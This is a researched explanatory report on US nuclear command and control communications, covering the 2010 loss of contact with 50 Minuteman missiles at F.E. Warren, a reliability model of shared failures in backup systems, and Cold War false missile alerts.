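# Cyber vulnerabilities and documented failures of nuclear command communications

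## What is a nuclear command network, and what can go wrong in it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, command posts, links and procedures through which a state warns, directs and restrains its nuclear forces. It carries news of an attack to the country's leaders and their orders to the crews who hold the weapons. Most of what the public knows about such systems concerns the United States, which publishes budgets, congressional inquiries and occasionally a redacted manual, but keeps most of the detail secret. Parts of the American system are decades old and have malfunctioned more than once. The Pentagon is now replacing much of it with digital equipment, which raises the question of whether a hacker could break it, as well as how it might fail.

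*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, lists the functions that the Pentagon gives NC3: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing forces and managing them. Most of this is daily work unrelated to a crisis.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives an estimate of 250 separate ground, air and space systems in the network. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) projects that running and renewing them will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034, before any overruns: $78 billion for early warning, $41 billion for communications and $35 billion for command and control. About half of the total, $79 billion, would pay for modernization.

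### One warning, one order

If a missile were launched from a silo in Russia, an American infrared satellite would detect the heat of its engine almost at once. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study of launch authority, describes the steps that follow. Ground stations process the satellite's data and send the result to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado Springs; US Strategic Command in Omaha, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Duty teams tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. Roughly ten minutes after launch, ground radars should detect the missile in mid-flight and give a better idea of where it will land.

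Robert Kehler, a retired general who led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that increasingly senior officials meanwhile join the call until, if necessary, someone brings in the president. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably skip the intermediate steps. Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, describe a formal notification procedure that runs through the White House Military Office. Others with experience of the system have said the notification could be as casual as a call to the president's mobile phone.

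A launch order starts with the president. A military aide stays close to him with a briefcase, the "football", which holds a book of prepared strike options and secure communications equipment. The president proves his identity with a code on a plastic card, the "biscuit", but the code cannot launch weapons by itself. The command center then turns his choice into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted order reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. This step could take one minute.

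For the land-based Minuteman missiles, the message goes to launch control centers, the underground posts from which two-person crews monitor and can launch them. Each crew checks the message against sealed codes from its own safe, enters the number of the strike plan, unlocks the missiles and turns its keys at the set time. Five crews share a squadron of 50 missiles, and each crew's key turn counts as a vote. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would still launch if three crews refused. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the firing key, and the launch reportedly takes four people. Bruce Blair, a command and control expert quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2021), put the delay at two minutes for the Minuteman force and 15 minutes for submarines, and said the order could not be reversed.

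A bomber crew must also receive, decode and authenticate a message before it can release a weapon. Long before that, commanders may send crews to their aircraft, or order the aircraft to take off, only so that the bombers survive. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the report of their inquiry, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) stressed that many further steps, all controlled by senior leaders, separate that precaution from an attack mission.

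If the fixed command posts are lost, aircraft take over their work. The E-4B, a modified Boeing 747, can serve as a flying command center for the president. The E-6B relays orders to submarines and can itself launch Minuteman missiles.

### Always and never

A nuclear command network must meet two requirements. An authorized order must always get through, even after a nuclear attack has wrecked part of the network, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. Cortino and Murphy describe these requirements as being in opposition. Every code, lock and second key that guards against an unauthorized launch can also fail and block a genuine order.

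Strategic Command tries to quantify "always". Its 2020 instruction, which Hayes (2026) examined in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* after a freedom-of-information request, defines reliability as the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything needed to commit a weapon. The command also grades individual links. One radio connection between airborne command posts and missile silos gets the top rating at 99 percent connectivity and is rated unacceptable below 96 percent. The results are secret. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost connectivity with the nuclear force once in 27 months, and that he could not effectively explain why a system built 50 years earlier worked so well. Hayes objects that planners omit the reliability figure when they estimate whether a weapon will reach its target, which leaves the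 overall odds unknown.

The protections that enforce the "never" rule include the sealed codes, the paired keys and permissive action links (locking devices that have guarded American weapons since the 1960s). Knight-Boyle judges the chance of a launch without a presidential order to be extremely low. But a president who orders a launch because of a false warning breaks neither rule, since the order is authorized and gets through. The only protections against such a launch are the quality of the warning and the time available to question it.

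### Why minutes matter

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the American coast perhaps half that. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, after allowing time for officers to assess the warning and carry out an order. The deadline exists because silos and command posts are at known locations. To use them before they are destroyed, the president would have to launch on warning, which means firing while the attacking missiles are still in the air and the only evidence is sensor data.

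No rule requires the president to launch before incoming missiles land. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that current policy allows a president to "ride out" an attack and retaliate later with the surviving forces, especially submarines. Defenders of the current posture base their case on this option and doubt that any president would mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. Critics answer that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that acting on one within half an hour would have started a nuclear war by mistake. The two sides disagree about how a frightened president would behave with only minutes to decide, which is hard to settle from policy documents.

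The main safeguard is to check every warning with two different kinds of sensor, which the Pentagon calls "dual phenomenology". Satellites look for the heat of a rocket engine, while radars detect solid objects by bouncing radio waves off them. Sunlight or a natural event in the atmosphere can look like a rocket plume to a satellite's infrared sensor, but it gives a radar nothing to track. Radars also produce false warnings. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

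Ambiguous signals were common in 1979 and 1980. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences among the command posts about sensor readings or adjustments from January 1979 to June 1980, and another 147 about detections of possible threats to North America. Four incidents in 1979 and 1980 led to the next level of conference, which brought in officers as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. No incident had ever reached the top level, which includes the president.

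Hypothetical figures show why a second sensor helps. Suppose the satellites have a one in 1,000 chance of falsely reporting an attack on a given night, and the radars have the same chance. If the two errors are unrelated, the chance of both on the same night is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. But if a computer that handles both reports has a one in 10,000 chance of turning both into false reports of an attack, the chance of a false double report rises a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000, and better sensors would barely reduce it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts at once.

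Real warning systems share parts. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026) studied a redacted 2011 manual on missile warning and found that the same satellites and ground stations are used to warn regional commanders of short-range missiles and to warn of an attack on the United States. Regional commanders accept more false alarms in exchange for speed because the missiles they face have very short flight times. Warning of an attack on the United States must be "unambiguous". Yet according to the manual, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never eliminate it, and Hayes thinks it close to delusional to build procedures on unambiguous information. Waiting for the second sensor, radar, also takes time, and a president in a hurry could decide before the radars detected anything.

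### Kinds of damage, and their causes

Security specialists classify harm to an information system by whether it affects availability, integrity or confidentiality. Availability means that the system works when someone needs it. The Air Force partly lost availability in October 2010, when launch crews in Wyoming could no longer communicate with 50 Minuteman missiles.

Integrity means that the data are correct. In June 1980 it failed at NORAD, in a device that packaged warning messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to test the lines, with zeros for the number of attacking missiles. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, and screens in Omaha and at the Pentagon showed incoming missiles. The sensors had detected none. Having two kinds of sensor could not prevent this error, because it arose after the sensors had sent their data.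 Officers caught it because Omaha and the Pentagon also received some sensor data directly, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and screens at different posts showed different attacks.

Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and a breach may produce no symptoms. Chatham House, the London policy institute, gives the example of an intruder who copies the technical specifications of NC3 systems and studies them for a way to interfere later. It also cites a 2018 finding by the Pentagon's inspector general that some sites transmitted technical information about missile defenses without encrypting it. Missile defense is a separate system, but it shares some radars with nuclear warning.

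A malfunction is a fault that nobody intended. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone ever has. An attack is a deliberate act by an adversary. The 1980 chip failure was a malfunction, and the investigation of it uncovered two vulnerabilities: NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts, and its test message had the same format as a real attack report. NORAD corrected both. It is reasonable to infer that a saboteur able to alter messages at that point in the system could have produced the same false screens, but Hart and Goldwater reported that the cause in 1980 was a broken part.

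Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration until the error recurred. Several companies and laboratories then examined the suspect chip and ruled out tarnished pins as the cause. To establish that an error came from an attack rather than a fault, investigators would need more than an alarming display. They would need evidence that someone had interfered with the system, such as malicious code, an unauthorized login or an altered component. A known weakness may also not be exploitable in practice, and Chatham House acknowledges that experts disagree about how serious the cyber threat to these systems is.

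### Grades of evidence

Because so much of the subject is secret, it matters who vouches for a claim. The strongest public evidence is an official finding from a body with access to the system and a duty to report on it, such as the 1980 Senate inquiry. Named witnesses such as Kehler and Blair come next. They put their reputations behind what they said, though a witness may be out of date or loyal to the institution he served. An anonymous source may know just as much, but outsiders cannot check that person's access or motives. Knight-Boyle, for example, relies on unnamed people with planning experience for the claim that Strategic Command could devise a small new strike option fairly quickly in a crisis. Inference from known facts ranks last. For instance, the 2011 warning manual mentions "walkers", and Hayes infers that they are probably watch officers who carry information from console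 to console.

Each grade applies to an individual claim, not to the whole document. The figure of 250 systems appears in an official briefing by the Congressional Research Service, which attributes it only to "some". Cortino and Murphy, citing an earlier edition of that briefing, report it as "over 250". Official documents can also be outdated or censored. The 2011 manual may no longer be in force, and the released copy omits the ten measures Strategic Command uses to judge its regional warning system. Careful writers can disagree even on simple facts. Knight-Boyle says an E-4B is always ready to take off within minutes, while Cortino and Murphy say one is always in the air.

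## What happened to the fifty missiles at F.E. Warren in October 2010?

In the early hours of 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed Minuteman III missiles. Contact began to return about 45 minutes later. Air Force investigators traced the failure to a circuit card that sat slightly out of its slot. Much is publicly known about the outage because Jules Zacher, a Philadelphia lawyer who campaigns for openness about nuclear weapons, published a collection of Air Force emails, internal reports and phone transcripts. The official statements from the first week are less reliable, because they conflict with one another and with outside experts on how long the failure lasted, whether it had happened before and whether the president could still have fired the missiles.

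### How a squadron is wired

Warren's missile field covers 9,600 square miles of Wyoming, Colorado and Nebraska. It has 150 silos and 15 launch control centers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Field Vigilance* (2012). Each silo, which the Air Force calls a launch facility, holds one missile and is unstaffed. The control centers lie some 60 feet underground. Each squadron, including the 319th, where the failure occurred, has five of them, and each center is normally responsible for ten missiles.

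The outage affected a third of the 150 Minuteman missiles at Warren and a ninth of the 450 in the country. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), a story for the military's own press service, mistakenly placed all 450 at the Wyoming base. Voice of America's *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (2010) correctly reported that they were spread across Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota.

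All the sites in a squadron share one buried cable system, which crews depend on to know whether their missiles are in working order. A center's computer queries its missiles, and equipment at each silo replies with the missile's condition. Because the five centers use the same cable, each has to transmit in its own time slot. Lieutenant General Frank Klotz, who then led Global Strike Command, the Air Force's headquarters for nuclear missiles and bombers, explained the weakness of this arrangement in an interview for Popular Mechanics' *Is Our Nuclear Stockpile Safe* (2010). He compared the centers to five people on two-way radios tuned to one frequency, where nobody can get through if one person holds down the talk button.

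When a center can no longer communicate with a launch facility, the missile's status changes to "LF Down". Marc Ambinder, who reported the story for The Atlantic, wrote that the silo's intrusion and warhead separation alarms also go offline in this status. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) quotes the passage.

LF Down in a single missile is a nuisance, and crews have procedures for it. John Noonan, a former launch officer at Warren, told Wired that he had seen it happen to perhaps three or four missiles in 300 shifts of 24 hours, and had never heard of 50 dropping out together (*Communication With 50 Nuke Missiles Dropped in ICBM Snafu*, 2010). Coincidence could not plausibly explain 50 simultaneous failures of such a rare kind, so the cause had to be something the missiles shared.

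### The night of the outage

On Friday afternoon, about ten hours before the trouble started, a maintenance worker installed a new circuit card in a computer called the Weapons System Processor, according to released Air Force records that reporters examined for VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*. The card later lost contact with its connector.

According to Klotz, the crews ran into the problem at 1:40 on Saturday morning. One launch control center was transmitting when it should have been silent. Its signals collided with the other centers' traffic, and the crews received several error codes, including LF Down. Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, a spokesman for Global Strike Command, told Cronk that the information reaching them was "unverifiable". For a while, the crews could not trust the integrity of the data they received, in addition to the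 loss of availability.

Thomas said the center had transmitted in the wrong time slot, while Klotz thought it had transmitted continuously. The difference affects how many missiles would drop out. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the five centers has one second in a five-second cycle. If the third center transmits a second late, it disrupts its own queries and the fourth center's, but not the other three centers', so about 20 missiles drop out. If it transmits for the whole five seconds, all 50 do. Klotz's version seems to fit better, since the squadron lost all 50. The center's timing might also have drifted, so that it disrupted each of the others in turn.

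Shortly before two o'clock, a lieutenant at the base phoned a remote support center and said he had no idea what was happening. The crews could not tell whether a part had failed or someone had broken into the system. According to VICE News, they had to consider a renegade crew, someone splicing into the cable, or hackers getting in through the silos' radio receivers. Any of these might have started a launch countdown, which the crews could not have stopped without contact with the missiles.

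Klotz told reporters that the crews restored normal monitoring by isolating the faulty center and shutting it down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*. Thomas told the magazine that the crews then moved control of all 50 missiles to a single center and soon reconnected the other centers, except for one that the Air Force kept offline for study. Bruce Blair, a command and control expert who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, told NBC News for *Glitch disrupts Air Force nuke communications* that the Air Force has a standard checklist for computers that fall out of sync. Everyone shuts down and restarts, which takes about 45 minutes. He called the process "hair-raising and delicate" but said that it always works.

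Meanwhile the base had to make sure that nobody had tampered with the silos. Klotz said that closed-circuit television cameras at each silo showed no one at any of the 50 missiles. Security teams from the squadron and its neighbors then spent several hours checking every site in person and found no damage.

Noonan was not reassured. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer* that for 45 minutes there had been no awareness of the security situation around 50 nuclear missiles. That is an overstatement, because there were cameras. But Klotz acknowledged that cameras are not the primary means of checking security, and a camera trained on a silo cannot show what is traveling through the cable.

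At 3:17 the commanders on duty decided to wake a colonel. The caller began, "First of all, nothing has inadvertently launched and nobody is dead," then reported a "black squadron", meaning one the base could not see. Over the weekend, the Air Force's chief of staff told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who told the secretary of defense. President Obama was briefed on Tuesday, the day The Atlantic published the story.

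### The loose card

Early reports wrongly blamed a power failure. A senior defense official mistakenly told CNN that the trouble was a disrupted underground cable, in a story republished as TRANSCEND Media Service's *Air Force Lost Some Communication with Nuclear Missiles* (2010). By Wednesday, teams from Warren and from Hill Air Force Base in Utah had narrowed the search to a component small enough to hold in one hand, and were trying to reproduce the failure. Thomas would not yet say what was wrong with it. In a report carried by the Taipei Times, he said the fault could lie in the part, in its installation or in the way the system queried it. Until a permanent repair was possible, the Air Force gave its crews new procedures for handling a repeat more quickly.

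An investigators' report dated 15 November traced the failure to a replacement card that was not fully seated in its slot. *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force*, an Associated Press article (Burns, 2013), quotes the report's finding that the gap was one-eighth of an inch. VICE News puts it at one-sixteenth of an inch and says that either slight vibration had shaken the card loose or the worker had not pushed it in properly. The records do not fully establish which, but in either case the card itself was sound.

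The investigators wrote that the scenario "sounded very familiar." They had found the same problem in 1998, along with recommendations that the Air Force had never fully carried out. One recommendation was to check that the cards were level by laying a straightedge across their tops after replacing any of them. The investigators thought this check might have prevented the 2010 outage.

The November report is also the best reason to believe that the outage was an accident. Officials had said within days that they saw no sign of foul play, but they did not yet know the cause, and a quick check might have missed a skilled intruder. Investigators later identified a physical defect in a part that a worker had replaced ten hours before the outage, and they had a record of the same defect causing the same trouble before. That evidence can explain the sequence of events without an attacker.

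Blair and Klotz differed on the role of the equipment's age. Blair described the computers as 1950s-era technology. Klotz's first impression was that age had nothing to do with the failure, since the Air Force had modernized the components involved. Investigators found that a new card had failed because nobody checked that it was inserted straight, which fits neither view well.

### How long it lasted, and whether it had happened before

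Cronk reported an interruption of nearly 45 minutes and Klotz one of 46. The Associated Press (2010) reported "less than one hour", and Blair later wrote "nearly an hour". The figures differ mostly because each person was timing something different. Thomas's 45 minutes was the time the crews took to diagnose and isolate the fault. Klotz said that after 46 minutes they *began* restoring synchronization and status reports, which would be at about 2:26. The squadron-wide loss of contact probably lasted about 45 minutes, as the Air Force said, but recovery took much longer. The silo inspections took hours, and one center was still offline the following Wednesday.

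Officials also objected to the word "outage". Thomas said there had been no outright loss of communications, and CNN's sources called the loss partial. They were right in a narrow sense, because a jammed line still carries signals, but the distinction made little difference to the crews. The officer who woke the colonel told him that "nobody could see nothing".

Early accounts seem to contradict each other on whether this had happened before. An unnamed military officer told Ambinder that the service had never lost complete command and control of 50 missiles. Another unnamed official told Wired that something similar had happened at other missile fields. Thomas agreed with the second official, saying that Air Force engineers saw a resemblance to events in the late 1990s at Malmstrom in Montana and Minot in North Dakota, the other two missile bases. According to Voice of America, he said the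 same type of part had failed there.

The released records show that on 5 June 1998, while workers were fitting new cards in a computer at one missile base, a whole squadron's launch facilities briefly could not be monitored. It happened again on 28 August. VICE News does not name the bases, and Thomas gave no dates, but two incidents at two bases in the late 1990s look like the same pair. Together with the investigators' own comparison, this match settles the question about as well as public evidence can. The officer who spoke to Ambinder may have meant something narrower, since "complete" loss of control would include the loss of every backup. A launch officer at Warren might never have heard about two short failures at other bases years before, which would explain Noonan's surprise. The people who replaced circuit cards in 2010 apparently had not heard about them either.

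### Could the missiles still have been launched?

Speaking for the Air Force, Thomas said the missiles' wartime capability "was never affected". A Pentagon spokesman, Colonel David Lapan, said the airmen had still been able to carry out their mission. The senior defense official who spoke to CNN said, "Any time the president wanted to fire those missiles, he could have."

Blair contradicted this within days. He told NBC News that the 50 missiles were "not launchable" from the crews' computers and that the airborne backup was not in position to launch them either. If a launch order had come during those 45 minutes, the war plan would have gone ahead without those missiles. He repeated in 2017 that the crews could not have fired them on a president's order.

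The cable that carries status queries also connects the crews' consoles to the missiles, and it was jammed. No official explained publicly how a launch command from the crews would have got through. Officials told Cronk that an airborne launch control center would have taken over from the crews, and Ambinder's sources said that missiles in LF Down status could be controlled only from an aircraft. In saying so, they came close to conceding Blair's point that the crews could not have launched the missiles. "Could not" may still be slightly too strong, because a command might have got through the badly disrupted line, or the crews might have isolated the fault sooner in a war, though no commander would want to rely on either possibility.

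The second claim is that someone could still have launched the missiles. Aircraft can send launch commands to the silos by radio. Hayes lists regular trials of this system, including a yearly launch commanded from the air and a separate test of the connection between aircraft and silos, though the performance figures are classified. *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs*, a Federation of American Scientists article that plays down the whole affair, says that nobody had made the airborne launch posts ready that night, because the country was not in the middle of a nuclear war, but that somebody could have. Blair, a critic of the alert posture, said much the same about the aircraft's position, but he and the article disagree about how much it mattered.

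Both sides can therefore be right if they mean different time limits. The United States could have launched the 50 missiles once an aircraft was in place, but probably not in the first few minutes after an order. That delay matters for launching on warning, when the president has only minutes to decide. The claim that he could have fired at any time is true only if an aircraft was already in position, and the officials who made the claim did not say that one was.

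The outage did not leave the country defenseless, since bombers, submarines and the other 400 land-based missiles were unaffected. According to the Federation's article, the 50 warheads were about 3 percent of the weapons ready for use, and the number ready changes by more than that whenever a missile submarine enters or leaves port.

Both sides also had reasons to slant their accounts. The Senate was about to consider New START, an arms reduction treaty with Russia, and the administration did not want to hear that the remaining missiles were unreliable. Noonan, by then at a Washington think tank, argued that the treaty would make their reliability a bigger concern. Blair, a founder of Global Zero, which wants to abolish nuclear weapons, used the episode to argue for taking missiles off high alert. The main facts are easier to trust because they come from several people with different aims.

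### What the backups were worth

The Air Force cited redundancy as its general defense, saying in a statement that multiple backup systems had been working throughout. This defense has some merit, since the crews recovered by handing all 50 missiles to one healthy center. But the value of a backup depends heavily on what it shares with the system it backs up, and reliability engineers use a simple method called the beta-factor model to calculate the effect.

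Suppose two channels can each carry an order, and each has probability *p* of failing on a given day. The figures here are invented. If *p* = 0.01 and the failures are unrelated, the probability that both fail on the same day is *p* × *p*, or 0.0001. That is one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years.

Now suppose that some failures have a cause common to both channels. The model divides each channel's failures into a shared fraction, *b* (the "beta" of the name), and a private fraction, 1 − *b*. A shared failure takes out both channels at once, with probability *bp*. Otherwise both are lost only if each has a private failure on the same day, with probability ((1 − *b*)*p*)². The total is approximately:

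*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)²

If a tenth of failures are shared, then *b* = 0.1. The first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.009², or 0.000081. Their sum is about 0.0011, eleven times the figure for independent channels, so a double failure expected once in 27 years would instead happen every two and a half years. Shared failures account for almost all of this risk, although nine failures in ten still affect only one channel.

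Extra channels barely help, as the same invented figures show:

| Number of channels | Probability that all fail, if independent | Probability that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 5 | 0.0000000001 | 0.00100 |

Five independent channels would all fail together once in ten billion days. If a tenth of failures are shared, they would all fail together once in a thousand days, and adding more channels cannot bring the risk below *bp*. Going from two channels to five cuts the risk by about 7 percent, whereas keeping two channels and halving the shared fraction cuts it nearly in half.

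A Minuteman squadron has five launch control centers, which are meant to back one another up. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote in 2012 that if one center at Warren goes down, any of the other 14 can instantly take control of its missiles. That works when the failed center stops transmitting. In 2010 the faulty center kept transmitting on a cable that the other four also needed, and they could not take over until the crews had found and isolated it. The five centers had separate buildings, crews and computers, but they shared the cable and the system of taking turns on it, so this fault affected them almost as if they were a single channel.

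The aircraft are a better backup in this respect because they reach the silos by radio, which a jammed cable does not affect, but they are not always within reach. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a squadron-wide jam has a probability of 0.001 on any day and that no aircraft is within reach half the time. The chance of having neither the cable nor an aircraft is then 0.0005, so the aircraft only halve the risk, even though the two failures are unrelated.

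The model makes the crude assumption that a shared failure disables every channel completely and at once, and the values of *p* and *b* for Minuteman are not public. One outage in 2010 and two in 1998 are too few to estimate them, especially without knowing how many lesser failures occurred in between, but they do show that *b* is not zero. An official who cites the number of backup systems without saying what they have in common therefore omits the most important figure.

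### The review that Obama ordered

The circuit card explained the outage, but Obama wanted to know whether someone could cause such a failure on purpose. In a 2017 New York Times essay, reprinted by Gulf News as *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, Blair wrote that the president told investigators to keep looking for similar weaknesses, and that they found some. One was that hackers could have used internet connections at the Minuteman silos to shut down the missiles' flight guidance systems, which would have taken days or weeks to repair.

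The weakness Blair described would have disabled missiles, not launched them. He wrote that it had gone unnoticed for years and that the government had since corrected it. He cited unnamed "officials involved in the investigation" for its discovery. Other parts of the essay, such as a case involving a naval radio transmitter, also rest on his private interviews.

There is better evidence that a review took place. VICE News reported that Obama ordered an inquiry into whether a rogue actor could hack into the nuclear arsenal and launch an attack, and that the inquiry produced an 88-page report called "Red Domino", dated 11 December 2011. The report is classified, and Zacher's organization, Speaking Truth to Power, sued for its release under the Freedom of Information Act.

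The same article contains the strongest evidence against Blair. Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel who specializes in cybersecurity and co-wrote the report, said it had exposed no major cyber vulnerabilities. "Everything came back clean," he told VICE News. The article also describes the missile system as completely air-gapped, with no direct connection to the internet, which is hard to reconcile with silos that had internet connections.

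Blair and Morris may have been describing slightly different things. Blair's essay never names Red Domino; VICE News identified his claim with that report. Investigators might have found the guidance problem in another inquiry, or Morris might not have considered it major, particularly if the Air Force had already fixed it. A silo might also have had an outside connection, used for some secondary purpose, that did not directly reach the launch system. These explanations are guesses. Morris's denial carries more weight than Blair's claim because Morris is a named witness speaking about his own work, while Blair was relaying what unnamed people had told him. The denial is still not conclusive, since Morris had a service to defend and secrets to keep.

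The White House papers released so far offer little help in checking Blair's account of the guidance weakness. Barack Obama Presidential Library's *Records on the F.E. Warren Air Force Base Communication Outage* (2025) is a guide to 77 electronic records, most of them emails containing press clippings from the last five days of October 2010. Archivists released 55 in full and 18 in part, and withheld four. The main batch dates from more than a year before the completion of Red Domino, the only review known by name. Blair's account therefore still depends on unnamed officials, and one of Red Domino's co-authors disputes it.

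## What other failures are on record?

The 2010 outage at F.E. Warren was a lost link, the simplest kind of failure in the public record. In other cases, sensors or computers produced false data, or test material reached live screens. Officers must then decide whether the missiles on their screens exist, whereas with a lost link they must decide whether an attack has cut it. The best-known cases date from 1961 to 1983, and all but one are American.

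### Lost links

By late 1961 the United States relied mainly on a radar station at Thule, in Greenland, to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Air Defense Command's official history of these radars, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, describes two routes that carried Thule's warnings to NORAD in Colorado Springs. One used a submarine cable to Newfoundland and microwave relays across the United States. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador, where commercial circuits carried the warnings the rest of the way. If one route failed, the other would still carry the warnings. The radio route became fully operational on 15 September 1961.

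Ten weeks later, on 24 November, Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force headquarters for bombers and land-based missiles, lost contact with NORAD and Thule at the same moment. Its officers in Omaha had no alarming data, but the lines that went silent should have been independent. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, a newspaper story that appears to describe this incident, explains that duplicate circuits made a simultaneous cut impossible in theory. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, used the red telephone to his bases to order every bomber on alert to taxi to the runway. Twelve and a half minutes after his first order, half of SAC's bombers were waiting to take off.

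The crew of a B-52 flying near Thule reached the radar station by radio and reported that no attack had taken place, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group. The same account says that all the redundant lines between NORAD and SAC ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Disaster-Wise (2014), a blog, instead blames a telephone technician's error, and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's *Threatening Coincidence* blames an AT&T switch.

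These are all secondary accounts, and one contains a mistake. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation writes that SAC lost contact with three radar stations, but according to the official history, the third, in England, did not begin operating until September 1963. All three accounts trace the failure to a single point in Colorado, so the shared relay station is more credible than any of their explanations of what went wrong inside it. It is harder to trace how the fault was repaired.

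On the morning of 16 March 1967, a little over five years after the 1961 outage, a fault shut down all ten missiles of Echo Flight, at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, almost simultaneously. The missile wing's declassified unit history is the main source. The crew in the launch control center saw a "no-go" signal from each missile, so unlike the crews at Warren in 2010, they knew the missiles' condition. The rest of the missile force stayed on alert. Maintenance teams returned all ten missiles to service without replacing any equipment at the silos, which suggested that the missiles were sound.

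Engineers at Boeing, the contractor, later reproduced the shutdown by feeding a stray electrical pulse into the logic coupler. The remedy was to protect the equipment against such pulses. Nobody established for certain where the pulse came from, which helped a story spread that unidentified flying objects had disabled the missiles. The wing's historian recorded that investigators had looked into the rumors and rejected them.

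### Test data on live screens

In November 1979, NORAD planned to test new warning software at its headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. The test included a simulated Third World War, which the U.S. Space Force says was meant to run on an off-line backup system. On 9 November the simulation reached the live displays.

NORAD's screens showed a mass attack that included more than 200 missiles from submarines, according to a top-secret memo from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter, now public in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The attack was simulated. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that this was worse than earlier glitches because the simulation showed a realistic attack on command centers, bombers and missile silos, and because it appeared at four command posts at once, so it did not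 look like a local fault.

NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's flying command post took off without him. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also reacted. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown's version is the better evidence because, although he was defending his own department, he was writing in secret to a president who could check what he said.

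Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon found contradictions in the data they received directly from some of the sensors. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. Brown wrote that officials correctly concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation says that eight minutes passed before NORAD said it was confident there was no attack. Either figure is a large part of the time a president would have had to decide.

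Test software somehow passed its simulated attack to the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not replicate the exact failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary, calls this a distortion.

The Pentagon therefore acted to prevent a repeat of the error without fully explaining how it had happened. Brown told Carter that the error could not recur because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without first coordinating and warning everyone concerned. NORAD also built a separate test center outside the mountain, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor.

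Before that center opened, test data entered the system as real data twice more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March 1980, the computer at a new radar site in the western United States classified a simulated target as a real one. The next day, during a satellite test, an operator in Australia set a switch incorrectly after receiving a mistaken instruction. NORAD convened a routine conference each time, and no forces moved. The organizers of the second test had briefed everyone 72 hours ahead and kept a voice line open. These improved procedures did not prevent the error, but they let the people watching know at once what had happened.

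### False data

The radar at Thule raised its first alarm on 5 October 1960, days after it began operating, when its beams bounced off the rising moon and set off the highest alarm level at NORAD. The computer predicted no points of impact, so the staff treated the alarm as false. According to the Air Defense Command history, engineers then blocked lunar echoes from the computer. They later dealt with false alarms from passing vehicles, maintenance equipment and orbiting satellites.

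These fixes worked against known sources of error, but new sources kept appearing. Delores Knipp, a space physicist, told CBS News that during a solar storm in 1967, SAC was preparing more aircraft for launch while Air Force space weather officers were still trying to convince their superiors that the sun was to blame.

In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo misidentified an old rocket body as a missile. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) that the radar had shown the launch "with high confidence". Strictly, the duty officer should have called a conference that included Brzezinski and the secretary of defense, but he considered it and held off.

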